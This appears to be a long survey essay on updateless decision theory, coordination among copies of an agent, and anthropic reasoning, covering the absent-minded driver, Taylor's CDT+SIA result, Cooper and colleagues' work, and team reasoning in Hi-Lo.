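The agent would escape if it trusted that its twin's request was linked to its own. Let a be the probability that the twin asks for $20 if the agent does, and b the probability that the twin asks for $10 if the agent does. The agent asks for $20 whenever 20a is greater than 10b. An agent that thinks its twin is equally likely to match either request therefore correctly asks for $20, even if it expects a match only 10% of the time.

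### Whether UDT 1.0 can already coordinate

In a discussion with Nesov and Dai, McAllister argued that UDT 1.0 doesn't need to be replaced, because a UDT 1.0 agent with a suitable mathematical intuition wins the numbering game. As McAllister's note describes it, M must return probabilities that add up to 1 for each input and output, but the theory doesn't settle how M works. So suppose M is certain of the following:

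| | If it outputs A | If it outputs B |
|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | The other outputs B: $20 | The other outputs B: $0 |
| Copy 2 | The other outputs A: $0 | The other outputs A: $20 |

Copy 1 outputs A, copy 2 outputs B, and they collect the $20. The predictions are also reasonable, since each copy is right about what the other does.

Nesov called this cheating because McAllister had worked out the right answer and then written it into M, the mathematical intuition. Someone who can choose a new M for each game can make the agent do anything, including the worst available action. Nesov regarded the mathematical intuition as a general algorithm that computes its estimates from the description of the world, and he thought the problem was to find out how such an algorithm should work.

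McAllister replied with three conditions on M, none of which mentions the best outcome:

- M is certain which history would follow each output.
- The agent gets the utility it expects from the output it chooses.
- If something interfered with the agent and changed its output on one input only, M would correctly predict the resulting history.

There are 16 ways to fill in the table with certainties, and McAllister eliminated the bad ones case by case. The same result follows from a shorter argument. If both copies output A, then by the second condition copy 1 expects $0 from A, and by the third it correctly predicts that changing its own output to B would yield $20. It would therefore have chosen B, which is a contradiction. The same argument rules out both copies outputting B. This leaves only two versions of M, one for each optimal policy.

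These conditions require the copies' outputs to form a Nash equilibrium. That is enough in the numbering game, where every equilibrium in definite outputs is optimal, but not in the game with $10 and $20. Suppose M assigns probability 1 to the twin asking for $10. The agent asks for $10, gets what it expected, and correctly predicts that asking for $20 would yield nothing. All three conditions hold, but the agent still does badly. McAllister had warned that the third condition would probably need to be much subtler for other problems.

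Nesov also objected to the first condition. Two versions of M survive, and nothing in the game favours either. An algorithm that can't infer which is right ought to be uncertain. McAllister suggested choosing between them with an alphabetical rule, but a designer who applies that rule is picking a joint policy for the agent.

Nesov thought uncertainty might still leave room for a slight lean, since "1" and "2" are different inputs and an agent with limited time may happen to prove different things about them. A slight lean could be enough for the copies to coordinate. Suppose M treats the copies as independent and gives a 51% chance that copy 1 outputs A and a 51% chance that copy 2 outputs B. Copy 1 then values A at $10.20 and B at $9.80, copy 2 has the reverse values, and they coordinate. But if M instead gives each copy a 51% chance of outputting A, both choose B to differ from the other,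 and they get nothing. Dai objected that something in the algorithm has to treat the two cases differently, and he could find nothing in UDT 1.0 that does. Nothing in the theory ensures that an accidental lean will be one that lets the copies coordinate.

*Functional Side Effects* offers another defence of UDT 1.0. An agent could consider how it arrives at its output as well as what the output is, and look for a way of choosing A that goes along with the other copy choosing B. It might then decide to run UDT 1.1. A commenter compared this to the UDT2 proposal, in which the agent chooses a program to turn into. Another pointed out that UDT2 seems to be just UDT 1.0 with outputs restricted to the form "turn into program T at time t".

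The copies tend to give the same output, so they tend to fail when they output letters directly. Self-modification works because both copies can output "turn into UDT 1.1" and then choose different letters. But the agent still solves the game by computing a joint policy. UDT 1.0 only decides to do so, and that decision is the self-modification that Demski and colleagues needed extra assumptions to rule out.

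### Selecting equilibria or making them reachable

Since every instance has the same preferences, one can treat the instances as players in a game with a common payoff. The best joint policy is then always a Nash equilibrium, because if one instance could raise the common payoff by changing only its own act, a better joint policy would exist. But some equilibria are not the best policy, such as asking for $10 after either face of the coin.

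Two participants in a LessWrong discussion accepted this picture but disagreed about what UDT 1.1 adds. One thought UDT 1.1 selects a good equilibrium from several. The other thought it makes equilibria reachable that UDT 1.0 can't reach, and proposed two games to show that this is different from selecting among equilibria.

In one game, Alice and Bob are in separate rooms, each with two numbered buttons. They get $100 each if both press button 1, $200 each if both press button 2, and nothing if they press different buttons. The game has two equilibria, but UDT 1.0 is supposed to be enough to reach the better one. If Alice and Bob run the same code on the same observation, the agent can prove that pressing button 2 leads to $200.

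This works only if Alice and Bob have exactly the same observation. If their rooms differ in some detail that enters the input, the threshold is again one third, because the payoffs are ten times those of the game with $10 and $20. The other participant made the related point that UDT 1.0 solves this game by assuming a correlation between the players, but has no mechanism that would reliably produce that belief.

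In the second game, an experimenter tells each player which button to press, and the two instructions may differ. Both players win $500 if both obey, $100 if only one obeys, and nothing if neither does. Obeying is better whatever the other player does, so there is only one equilibrium, yet UDT 1.0 is said to miss it.

This claim assumes an agent that acts on proofs. A UDT 1.0 agent told to press button 1 looks for a theorem of the form "if every instance that is told to press 1 obeys, the payoff is u". It won't find one, because the other player may have been told to press button 2. The agent's response to that instruction is a separate output, which the theorem's condition doesn't settle. A UDT 1.1 agent looks for theorems about whole policies, and it can prove that pressing whichever button the experimenter names yields $500.

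The result changes if the agent uses probabilities. Let a be the probability that the other player obeys if the agent does, and let b be the probability that the other player obeys if the agent doesn't. Then

- obeying is worth $500 × a + $100 × (1 − a) = $100 + $400 × a
- disobeying is worth $100 × b

Obeying is worth at least $100 and disobeying at most $100. They tie only if a is 0 and b is 1, meaning the agent is certain that the other player will do the opposite of whatever it does. With these payoffs, no correlation makes disobeying strictly better, not even the negative correlation that the participant who favoured equilibrium selection thought might be the source of the difficulty. A proof-based agent can prove both bounds, and could reach the same conclusion if it could use them. It fails only because it requires an exact figure.

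So the button game shows that UDT 1.0 can't reach the sole equilibrium only if the agent reasons in one rather strict way. What UDT 1.1 adds depends on the game and on how the agent estimates consequences. In the game with $10 and $20, a UDT 1.0 agent that uses probabilities can reach either equilibrium, so UDT 1.1 helps by selecting the better one. In the numbering game, a UDT 1.0 agent whose intuition treats the letters and the numbers symmetrically reaches neither optimal policy, so UDT 1.1 helps by making one reachable. The participant who proposed the two games conceded that the difference may become less clear outside proof-based settings, and that nobody will know until someone formalises the mathematical intuition.

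### When separate choices add up

Simple algebra shows why the three games fail or succeed. Let x be the probability that one instance takes a particular act, and y the probability that the other does.

| Game | The act | Common payoff | Effect of raising x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbering | Choose A | 20x + 20y − 40xy | 20 − 40y |
| $10 or $20 | Ask for $20 | 10 − 10x − 10y + 30xy | 30y − 10 |
| Obeying the experimenter | Obey | 100x + 100y + 300xy | 100 + 300y |

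Each payoff includes a term in xy, so what one instance gains by changing its choice depends on what the other does. In the numbering game, raising x helps if y is below one half and hurts if y is above it. In the game with $10 and $20, raising x helps only if y is above one third. In the button game it always helps, so an instance can choose well without knowing anything about the other player.

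If there were no xy term, the effect of raising x would be a constant. The payoff would then be affine, which means that it is a constant plus a sum of terms that each depend on one instance's choice. For a policy π that takes act a after history h with probability π(a | h), this has the form

V(π) = c + Σ w(h, a) × π(a | h)

where the sum runs over all histories and acts and the weights w don't depend on π. Each instance can simply take the act with the largest weight at its own history, and together these acts form the best policy. Counterfactual mugging also has this form, because the act after heads is the agent's only choice, so UDT 1.0 handles the problem correctly.

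UDT 1.01, which a LessWrong writer known as Diffractor proposed in 2024, builds on this observation to reduce the computation that UDT 1.1 requires. UDT 1.1 has to compare every possible policy. If an agent gets one of two observations at each step and chooses between two acts, there are 1,023 different histories of fewer than ten observations, and so 2¹⁰²³ policies, or roughly 9 × 10³⁰⁷. No shortcut works for every environment, because an environment could reward one particular policy and punish even the smallest departure from it.

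Diffractor therefore considers environments in which the probability of each next observation is an affine function of the agent's policy. Describing such an environment over ten steps takes about four million numbers, whereas an arbitrary one takes more numbers than there are policies. But this restriction isn't enough to make UDT 1.0 optimal, because expected utility may still not be affine in the policy.

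Diffractor's example is the Surprise Game. The agent can take a safe reward of 0.5 or fight a monster. Fighting is worth 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is prepared, and the monster is prepared with the same probability, p, that the agent has of fighting. The expected utility is

0.5 × (1 − p) + p × (1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p²

This is highest at p = 1/4, where it equals 9/16. The agent makes only one choice in this game, but the effect of that choice on its utility depends on how likely the agent was to make it.

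Ordinary plans can have the same feature. An opportunity that is hard to exploit is worth taking only if the agent is likely to exploit it well later, so the best act now depends on what the policy prescribes for other moments.

UDT 1.01 only improves the policy locally. The agent keeps a forecast of what it will do after every history. For each act available now, it calculates how slightly raising that act's probability would change expected utility, and it takes the act with the best effect. In the Surprise Game, expected utility changes at a rate of 0.5 − 2p as p, the probability of fighting, increases. The agent therefore fights if its forecast of p is below one quarter and takes the safe reward if the forecast is above that.

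Although the agent never randomises, its choices should look random to it if it makes its forecasts with a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and gradually corrects any pattern of errors in them. If its forecast of fighting stayed below one quarter, the agent would always fight, and if the forecast stayed above one quarter, it would never fight, so the forecast would be wrong in both cases. The forecasts should therefore settle around one quarter, with the agent fighting about a quarter of the time and unable to predict when.

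If the payoff is affine, this method finds the best policy. Otherwise, it can be expected only to find a policy that no slight change at any one history would improve. The method does fairly well in the numbering game. If the forecast is exactly one half for each copy, neither has a reason to change, but if the forecast differs even slightly between the two numbers, repeated small corrections will lead to one of the optimal policies.

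In the game with $10 and $20, an agent whose forecast for both faces of the coin starts below one third settles on asking for $10. Diffractor expects that the huge number of dimensions in a realistic policy space will usually prevent such traps, as it seems to when people train large models by similar methods. This is unproven, and more dimensions don't always help. If eleven instances all had to make the same request to be paid, and each treated the others as independent, each would ask for $20 only if it gave every other instance at least a 48% chance of doing so, compared with 33% for two instances.

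### What the instances have to share

UDT 1.1 avoids these traps by having every instance compute the same f*. Dai called the fix straightforward for agents that already have the same code and preferences, but several other things also have to match.

The need for common preferences is clearest in a case from the comments on *Functional Side Effects*. Copy 1 will be terminated if the two copies choose matching letters, and copy 2 will be terminated if they don't. An agent that cares equally about both copies is indifferent between all four policies, because exactly one copy survives under each. But if each copy cares only about itself, there is no joint policy that both want to follow. The post's author would then choose at random, so that the other copy couldn't exploit a predictable choice. Coordination between agents with different code or different preferences is a separate problem.

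The instances also need the same prior. Suppose we change the numbering game so that the policy AB pays $12 to each copy if it rains and $10 if it doesn't, while BA pays $10 if it rains and $12 if it doesn't. Copy 1 thinks rain is 60% likely, so it values AB at $11.20 and BA at $10.80, and it outputs A. Copy 2 thinks rain is 40% likely, so it prefers BA, under which it also outputs A. Both copies follow UDT 1.1 correctly and get nothing. The same thing could happen to two copies with the same prior if they looked at different parts of the sky and updated before choosing a policy. If they choose before updating, they still share a prior, so each can work out what the other will output.

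The copies fail in the same way in the original game if they break ties differently. If copy 1 takes the alphabetically first of the best policies and copy 2 takes the last, copy 1 follows AB and copy 2 follows BA. Both output A, although each has chosen an optimal policy.

The copies also have to agree on the set of possible inputs. Copy 1 will never receive the input "2", but its policies must still assign an output to "2". Otherwise it is choosing only for itself, as in UDT 1.0. *A Short Note on UDT* makes the related point that an input-output map can include inputs that are possible for some agents and impossible for others. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and a perfect predictor, for instance, an agent that always takes both boxes will never see the million, but its policy still has to include a response to seeing it. McAllister also worried that an agent that can't put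 a limit on its own future memory has infinitely many possible inputs, and so infinitely many policies, with possibly no best one among them. Nesov answered that the procedure defines a good decision but doesn't describe how to compute one, so an agent with limited resources could approximate it.

The instances must agree about what counts as an input. *Functional Side Effects* objects that UDT 1.1 has copy 1 choose as though it completely controlled copy 2, when copy 1 has already seen its number and can settle only its own output. A commenter replied that the agent stores the number without looking at it, chooses a policy, and only then reads the number. On this account the agent is just running its program in that order, not ignoring anything it knows or keeping to an earlier commitment. Whether to describe copy 1 as controlling copy 2 is then mostly a matter of wording.

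The author accepted this for an agent that hasn't yet processed its input. But in Dai's story, Omega tells the agent its number before explaining the game. If the number has already changed the agent's probabilities or preferences, it may be too late for the agent to set it aside. The two eventually agreed that the input is whatever information the agent has not yet received or processed, and that everything else it knows is part of its code. The commenter added that if an agent's probabilities or utilities have changed, it is closer to the theory's spirit to say that a different agent has replaced it. By this standard, two copies that each absorbed their number before hearing the rules may no longer be running the same code, in which case UDT 1.1 doesn't guarantee that they will choose the same policy.

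## Whether choice in the moment can reproduce the best policy

In UDT 1.1, each copy chooses a joint policy before it looks at its number, so it doesn't have to consider which copy it is when choosing. Another line of work starts with an agent that can't tell whether it is the real agent or a simulation inside the predictor. Such an agent may have an ordinary causal reason to follow the ex ante optimal policy. If this were always true, an agent could use causal decision theory to choose in the moment and still follow the best policy.

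Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, start with Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor simulates the agent, and the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the simulation or the real agent. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If it is real, taking one box costs it $1,000. Taking one box is therefore better in expectation by ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500, and it is better whenever the chance of being the simulation is above 1 in 1,001. As in counterfactual mugging, this argument requires the simulation to care about the real agent's money.

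Some predictors don't run a simulation. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent should perhaps still think it might be the prediction. Their reason is that if the agent expects something to act exactly as it does, it should treat that thing as an exact copy of itself.

### Counting instances

The argument needs a rule for how likely the agent is to be each instance. Suppose the predictor tosses a coin. After heads, she decides at random whether to fill the opaque box. After tails, she simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation takes only that box. She is right 75% of the time. The agent may be real after heads, real after tails, or simulated after tails.

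The Sleeping Beauty problem has the same structure. Beauty wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she can't remember any earlier awakening when she wakes. "Halfers" say she should still give heads a probability of 1/2. "Thirders" say 1/3, because a third of the expected awakenings follow heads. In the predictor's case, a halfer gives a probability of 1/4 to being the simulation and a thirder gives 1/3.

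The general form of thirding is the self-indication assumption. The probability of being in a situation s is proportional to the number of times one should expect an instance to be in it:

P(s | π) = N(s | π) / Σ N(s′ | π)

Here N(s | π) is the expected number of times s occurs if the agent has policy π, and the sum runs over all situations the agent can't tell apart from its own.

With a million dollars at stake, halfers and thirders both take one box, but they can disagree if the opaque box can hold only $2,500. Under the prior, taking one box is worth 0.75 × $2,500 = $1,875 and taking both is worth $1,000 + 0.25 × $2,500 = $1,625, so taking one box is the better policy by $250. A causal halfer compares ¼ × $2,500 = $625 with ¾ × $1,000 = $750 and takes both. A causal thirder compares ⅓ × $2,500 = $833 with ⅔ × $1,000 = $667 and takes one. Multiplying the thirder's margin of $166.67 by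 the expected number of instances, 1.5, gives the same $250 difference.

### The absent-minded driver

The same issue arises in a problem with no predictor, which the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in a 1997 paper on decisions with imperfect recall. A driver's route has two exits that look the same, and when he reaches one, he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1.

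If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. He does better by randomising. If he continues with probability p at each exit, his expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The expected payoff is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* gives the same solution and adds that people have traditionally found the causal analysis difficult. According to Arbital, the journal *Games and Economic Behavior* devoted a volume to the problem.

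The difficulty begins when the driver sees an exit. Under his plan he expects to see the first exit once and the second 2/3 of a time, so by the self-indication assumption he is at the first with probability 1 / (1 + 2/3) = 3/5. Suppose he now reconsiders and looks for the best probability q of continuing, to use from here on. From the first exit, q is worth 4q − 3q². From the second, it is worth 4(1 − q) + q = 4 − 3q. So he maximises

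3/5 × (4q − 3q²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3q)

and the answer is q = 1/3. He expects 1.8 from this and only 1.6 from keeping to 2/3. He seems to have a good reason to abandon the best plan, although he always knew he would come to an exit and has learned nothing surprising.

Yet a driver who continues with probability 1/3 gets only 1 on average. He can't settle on 1/3 either. If he expects to act that way, the probability that he is at the first exit rises to 3/4, and the same calculation then gives 1/2. Repeating the calculation leads to 4/9, which has an expected payoff of about 1.19 at the start of the trip.

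Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) that planning and acting do involve different considerations, but that no inconsistency follows. At an exit, the driver controls only what he does there, so he should hold his probability of continuing at the other exit fixed at 2/3 and ask what is best at this one. If he is at the first exit and continues, he will leave at the second with probability 1/3, so continuing is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2.

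| | At the first exit (probability 3/5) | At the second exit (probability 2/5) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Exit | 0 | 4 | 1.6 |

Both acts are worth 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. The figure of 1/3 came from assuming that his choice at the first exit also changes his choice at the second.

The reply leaves the 3/5 in place, which may seem odd if the driver has learned nothing. *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), a companion note by the same three economists, argues that absent-mindedness can change a person's probabilities without any new information. It describes a passenger who can't tell two exits apart, in a car that leaves the road with probability ½ at each. If he weights each exit by his expected number of visits to it, he will be two-thirds confident at either one that it is the first, although at the start he was certain that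 he would reach the first exit before the second.

Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) say that holding one's other choices fixed extends an idea of Strotz, the economist who distinguished precommitment from consistent planning. This restriction doesn't change the outcome for someone with perfect recall, but it removes the absent-minded driver's conflict between planning and acting. Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, would prevent the conflict by describing every problem so that no single course of events takes a person through two decision points they can't tell apart.

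Others think a tension remains. Milano and Perea report that in most existing papers the planned probability stops being optimal once the driver sees an exit and updates. In one of their two solutions, the driver considers beforehand whether he will be absent-minded at only one of the exits or at both. In a post about the dispute, also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Wei Dai urged readers not to dismiss such capable people as crazy before understanding how their mistakes arise, since readers might be making the same mistakes.

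### Taylor's result

The driver's indifference at 2/3 is no coincidence. Suppose he raises p slightly. At the first exit, which he passes once, continuing is better than leaving by 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p. At the second, which he reaches p times on average, it is worse by 3. The total effect on his expected payoff is

1 × (4 − 3p) + p × (−3) = 4 − 6p

which is the rate at which 4p − 3p² changes with p. A causal driver at an exit computes the same sum, except that the self-indication assumption divides both weights by 1 + p. That changes the size of the result but not its sign. So he wants to continue more often exactly when a slightly higher p would be a better policy.

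Jessica Taylor generalized the argument in *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (2016), where SIA stands for the self-indication assumption. In her setting, an agent passes through a series of states and acts in each one only on its current observation, with no memory of earlier ones. The number of steps has a finite expected value, and utility depends only on the final state. The absent-minded driver fits this description. So do both versions of Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging, if Omega predicts by running a copy of the agent.

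Taylor calls a policy locally optimal if every act that it gives some probability after an observation is a best act by causal decision theory, with self-indication probabilities for where the agent is. Suppose a policy fails this test after observation x, because it sometimes prescribes act b when act a would be better. Shift a little probability from b to a after x. The change in expected utility is then roughly the size of the shift multiplied by

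Σ N(s | π) × (value of a at s − value of b at s)

with the sum over the states that produce x. This is positive because the weights N(s | π) are the agent's probabilities before rescaling. The original policy was therefore not the best one. It follows that every ex ante optimal policy is locally optimal, which means that a causal agent expecting to follow it will never find a reason to deviate. Piccione and Rubinstein had already proved much the same thing in the paper that introduced the driver.

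An evidential agent needs different probabilities. An evidential driver treats what he does at this exit as evidence of what he does at the other, so one choice of q counts for both. If he also uses the self-indication assumption, and lets his probabilities vary with q, the value of q is (8q − 6q²) / (1 + q), and he continues with probability 0.53. He returns to 2/3 if he keeps the original probability of each whole trip and divides it equally among the exits he reaches on that trip. A commenter on Taylor's post showed that combining evidential reasoning with these probabilities also works generally, as long as the instances whose choices are correlated receive the same observation.

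### Stable policies that are not the best

The converse of Taylor's result is false. Suppose the payoff is 1 for leaving at the first exit, 0 for leaving at the second and 2 for driving past both. The best policy is always to continue. But a driver who expects always to exit will conclude that he is at the first exit. He expects that if he continued, he would leave at the second exit and get 0, so he exits now and gets 1. Always exiting is therefore stable. Continuing with probability 1/4 is also stable, because exiting and continuing then have the same expected payoff, 0.8, for a driver at an exit. Yet this is the worst policy, with an expected payoff of 0.875 from the start, compared with 1 for always exiting and 2 for always continuing.

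The cause is the same as in the game where two instances ask for $10 each when they could have had $20. Local optimality means only that changing a single choice can't improve the policy. Changing several choices together still might, and UDT 1.1 considers such changes from the start.

An agent that waits until the moment of choice and then follows the stable policy with the highest expected utility can pick the wrong policy. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two roads a driver is on, and he can't tell them apart. The tails road has one exit, where he gets 1 if he leaves and 0 if he continues. The heads road has two exits, and he gets 10 there unless he leaves at the second, in which case he gets 0. From the start, always exiting is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 1 = 5.5 and always continuing is worth ½ × 10 = 5. Both policies are stable. But a driver who always continues passes twice as many exits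 on the heads road, so on seeing an exit he gives heads a probability of 2/3 and expects 6.67. A driver who always exits expects 5.5. Choosing by these expectations would lead him to always continue, which is the worse policy from the start.

Another commenter on Taylor's post had raised this possibility, and thought it came down to the disagreement over counterfactual mugging. He gave several reasons to judge policies from the prior anyway, including that an agent with the ex ante optimal policy won't want to modify itself or hide evidence from itself. But the self-locating approach was supposed to make judging policies from the prior unnecessary.

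### Agents that are only partly alike

Taylor's setting contains only exact copies. Cooper and colleagues ask how far the approach extends when other parts of the world, which they call dependants, depend on the agent's policy in more complicated ways. A dependence function F gives a dependant's policy for each policy the agent might have.

In their main example, Dorothea and her identical twin Theodora have robbed a bank, and each must decide whether to testify against the other. Theodora decides twice, because a drug wipes her memory in between, and testifying on either occasion counts as betrayal. Dorothea gets 3 if neither betrays the other, 5 if only she does, 2 if both do and 0 if only Theodora does. Both may randomise. If Dorothea stays silent with probability p, she expects Theodora to stay silent on each occasion with probability

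F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Theodora would behave this way if she ran three simulations of Dorothea each time, followed the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite otherwise. Dorothea can therefore reason as if six simulated Dorotheas existed alongside the real one, and assign probability 6/7 to being simulated. If she is the real Dorothea, she loses 2 by staying silent, but if she is a simulation, her choice may decide the majority.

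Three policies are then stable: always testifying, staying silent with probability about 0.36, and staying silent with probability about 0.88. Their expected values under the prior are about 2.08, 1.68 and 2.19, respectively. Of all available policies, the third is the best and the second is the worst.

An exact model of this kind exists only if one can write F as a polynomial in the probabilities of the agent's acts, with no negative coefficients. Suppose a predictor always does something when the agent randomises evenly, but never does it when the agent always takes the same act. The predictor can't be relying on a finite number of simulated acts, because an evenly randomising agent will sometimes, by chance, take the same act in every simulation.

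Cooper and colleagues offer two solutions. If F is continuous, they can approximate it ever more closely by adding simulations, and some sequence of stable policies in the approximate problems approaches the ex ante optimal ones. This result is limited, because a sufficiently odd series of approximations can make many other policies stable too. If F is differentiable, the simulations need only reproduce the effect of small changes near the policy that the agent expects to follow. A policy is then stable exactly when shifting probability towards any act changes expected utility at a rate of zero or less. Every ex ante optimal policy meets this condition, but so does staying silent 36% of the time in the twins' problem, because the rate is also zero at a local minimum.

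The same holds for a rule called Generalised Generalised Thirding, which is defined without simulations. It weights each dependant by how strongly the dependant's policy responds to the agent's, and treats the agent's act as changing the dependant's act by a matching amount. In a second version of the twins' problem, staying silent for certain is best, and F contains a square root, so no exact simulation model exists. Dorothea's probability of being herself is 1/3 under a local simulation model and 1/6 under Generalised Generalised Thirding with the weights chosen in the paper, and she stays silent under both.

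It is hard to regard these weights as beliefs about where Dorothea is, because infinitely many sets would work and calculating them requires F, which already describes how everyone responds to her policy. Anyone who knows F and the payoffs can work out the best policy directly. Cooper and colleagues say they are looking for beliefs that would justify good policies, and they succeed in that.

Cooper and colleagues also measure policies by an evidential standard. If a predictor forecasts from an agent's DNA at birth, it is too late for a causal agent to gain by binding itself, but the beliefs they construct still lead the agent to take one box.

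### Where the approach breaks down

The agent must be able to randomise, and its instances must be able to randomise separately. Suppose the original driver cannot randomise. His best policy is then always to continue, which yields 1, but neither always continuing nor always exiting is stable. If he expects to continue, he thinks he is equally likely to be at either exit, so he wants to leave, which is worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2. If he expects to exit, he must be at the first exit, so he wants to continue and leave at the second for 4.

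Shared randomness causes a similar failure. In a problem from Cooper and colleagues, an agent may pay $1 for one of two boxes. A predictor has simulated the agent and put $3 in whichever box the simulation didn't take, or in a random box if the simulation took neither. An agent that can randomise independently of its simulation should pick a box at random, for an average gain of 50 cents. If the agent and its simulation always make the same random choice, the agent will always pick the empty box, so it should take neither. But a causal agent holds the simulation's choice fixed when it considers the case where it is the real agent. One of the boxes then has at least an even chance of holding the $3, so the agent pays for a box.

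The other failure occurs when F is discontinuous. A predictor has poisoned a bottle of wine if she expected the agent to drink it with any probability above zero. Drinking good wine is worth 1, not drinking is worth 0 and drinking poison is worth −100. The best policy is never to drink. Suppose the agent expects to follow it. If the agent is the prediction, its choice doesn't matter, because nobody is going to drink. If it is the person holding the bottle, the wine is certainly good, so drinking is worth 1. The agent therefore prefers to drink, so the best policy isn't stable.

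Cooper and colleagues prove that no reasonable self-locating beliefs can fix this. They require a theory of such beliefs to be faithful, which means that the agent gives some probability to being any exact copy that may exist, and thinks that choosing an act makes that copy more likely to take it. They also require the agent to give no probability to situations that can't occur under its policy. Under these conditions, the agent must believe that it is in front of good wine.

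The problem arises only if the jump is perfectly sharp. If the predictor poisons the wine with a probability 1,000 times the agent's probability of drinking, capped at 1, the best policy is to drink with a probability of about 1 in 202,000, and a causal agent with suitable beliefs can follow it. Real predictors are presumably never perfectly sharp, so the wine case is more a limit on the theory than a practical worry. The need for separate randomness is more serious, because two runs of the same deterministic program on the same input always give the same output.

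### What is left for policy selection

The claim that policy selection is dispensable can mean that the best policy never conflicts with good causal choices made along the way. Taylor's theorem and its extensions support this for a wide class of problems, provided the agent's instances share the same goals. These results weaken the objection that an updateless agent must knowingly act against its own interests in the moment, since an agent that is unsure which instance it is may have no such conflict. They don't help an agent that is sure which instance it is. For example, if the agent has seen the coin land heads and gives no probability to being inside Omega's prediction, causal reasoning still favors keeping the $100.

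The claim can also mean that an agent could find the best policy by causal reasoning alone, but that is false. The agent needs to know what it will do at other points before it can work out where it probably is or what its act will lead to. If it starts by expecting to follow a poor but stable policy, it will keep following that policy. Causal reasoning alone therefore can't choose among the stable policies. The agent could compare their value from the prior, but that is policy selection. Taylor suggests that the local test could still be a step towards faster algorithms, since an agent can apply it to one observation at a time.

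Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory uses no self-locating probabilities. The agent keeps the ordinary probabilities of the possible worlds, treats its decision as determining what every linked instance does, and picks the decision with the highest expected utility. The driver therefore maximises 4p − 3p² without assigning probabilities to which exit he has reached.

The theory also explains why halfers and thirders can both seem right about Sleeping Beauty. At each awakening, someone offers Beauty a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. If she cares about her total profit over all awakenings, buying at price c is worth ½ × (−c) + ½ × 2(1 − c), which is positive when c is below 2/3. If she cares about her average profit per awakening, it is worth ½ × (−c) + ½ × (1 − c), and she should pay at most 1/2. A thirder and a halfer would put these same prices on the ticket, but Beauty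 reaches them by deciding whether she cares about total or average profit.

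## What different agents must know to coordinate

In the last two sections, agents mostly had to coordinate with themselves. Dai called his fix for the numbering game straightforward only for agents that already share source code and preferences. He suspected that the general problem might have no solution, since reasoning about logical connections had failed to give a good outcome even for two copies of the same agent.

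Copies with identical code have the same view of the problem, preferences and way of breaking ties. Agents with different code need another source for all three, as well as a reason to expect the others to reason as they do.

### Same aims, different reasoning

The simplest case is Hi-Lo, a game Weirich (2007) uses in *Initiating Coordination* to ask how rational agents manage to coordinate. Two players who can't communicate each choose High or Low. Each gets 2 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low, and 0 if they choose differently. The payoffs have the same proportions as in the game where an agent asked for $10 or $20, but the players may now reason differently from each other.

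So a player should again choose High whenever the probability q that the other will choose it is above one third. But if the players respond only to what they expect of each other, nothing determines q. His partner will choose High if she gives more than a one-third chance to his doing so, so he has to estimate her estimate of him, then her estimate of that estimate, and so on without ever reaching a value. This is true even if both know the payoffs, know that they are both rational, and know that they both know this. Two rational players who each expect Low will both choose Low, and both expectations will be correct.

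In team reasoning, which Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed, a player asks what "we" should do instead of what he should do given the other player's likely choice. He sees that the best pair of acts is for both to choose High and does his part, without needing a value for q. UDT 1.1 works the same way, but its instances deal only with one another, whereas a team reasoner may be paired with someone who doesn't reason like this.

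Bacharach therefore described a "circumspect" form of team reasoning, which allows for partners who fail to join in. Suppose, with invented figures, that each player reasons as a team member with probability w and otherwise chooses Low. If team reasoners choose High, each player can expect 2w² + (1 − w)², because they get 2 if both reason as a team and 1 if neither does. If team reasoners choose Low, each player gets 1. High is better only if w is above two thirds. If players who don't reason as a team choose at random instead, High is better however rare team reasoners are. So a team reasoner needs some idea of how common team reasoning is and how the remaining players choose.

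Bacharach thought rationality permits team reasoning but doesn't require it. Weirich objects that team reasoning can lead people to act against their own preferences, even when those preferences already take everything into account. This objection has little force in Hi-Lo, where both players want the same thing, but it matters in a prisoner's dilemma.

Weirich's own solution uses only standards of individual rationality. Each player first forms the intention with the highest utility, then chooses the act with the highest utility. Intending to choose High gives a player a reason to choose it, since it is incoherent to hold an intention and knowingly fail to carry it out when one can. If his partner can foresee the intention, she will respond by choosing High, so the intention has good consequences and choosing High is then his best act. Each player must therefore know the other well enough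 to predict what they will intend. Weirich assumes that ideal players have this knowledge and doesn't explain how they acquire it.

Team reasoning also needs a single best outcome. In the numbering game, AB and BA are equally good, so a player who wants to do her part in the best joint policy doesn't know which part is hers. The copies broke this tie alphabetically. But if Omega labels two differently written programs with a spade and a club, the programs may order the symbols differently, and then a rule such as "take the first" can lead them to different policies. They could find out how the other orders the symbols by reading each other's code, or rely on a convention they both know.

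### How much mutual knowledge is enough

A convention is useful only if people expect each other to follow it. David Lewis's *Convention* (1969) explains how such expectations can rest on a public event, such as an announcement to people in the same room. Everyone has reason to believe that the announcement took place, and this gives them reason to believe both what was announced and that everyone else has reason to believe the announcement took place. The content is then common knowledge, and nobody has to work through an infinite series of beliefs about each other's beliefs.

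Robert Aumann formalized common knowledge in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). A fact is common knowledge if it is true in every world that can be reached from the actual world in any number of steps, where each step goes from one world to another that some agent can't tell apart from it.

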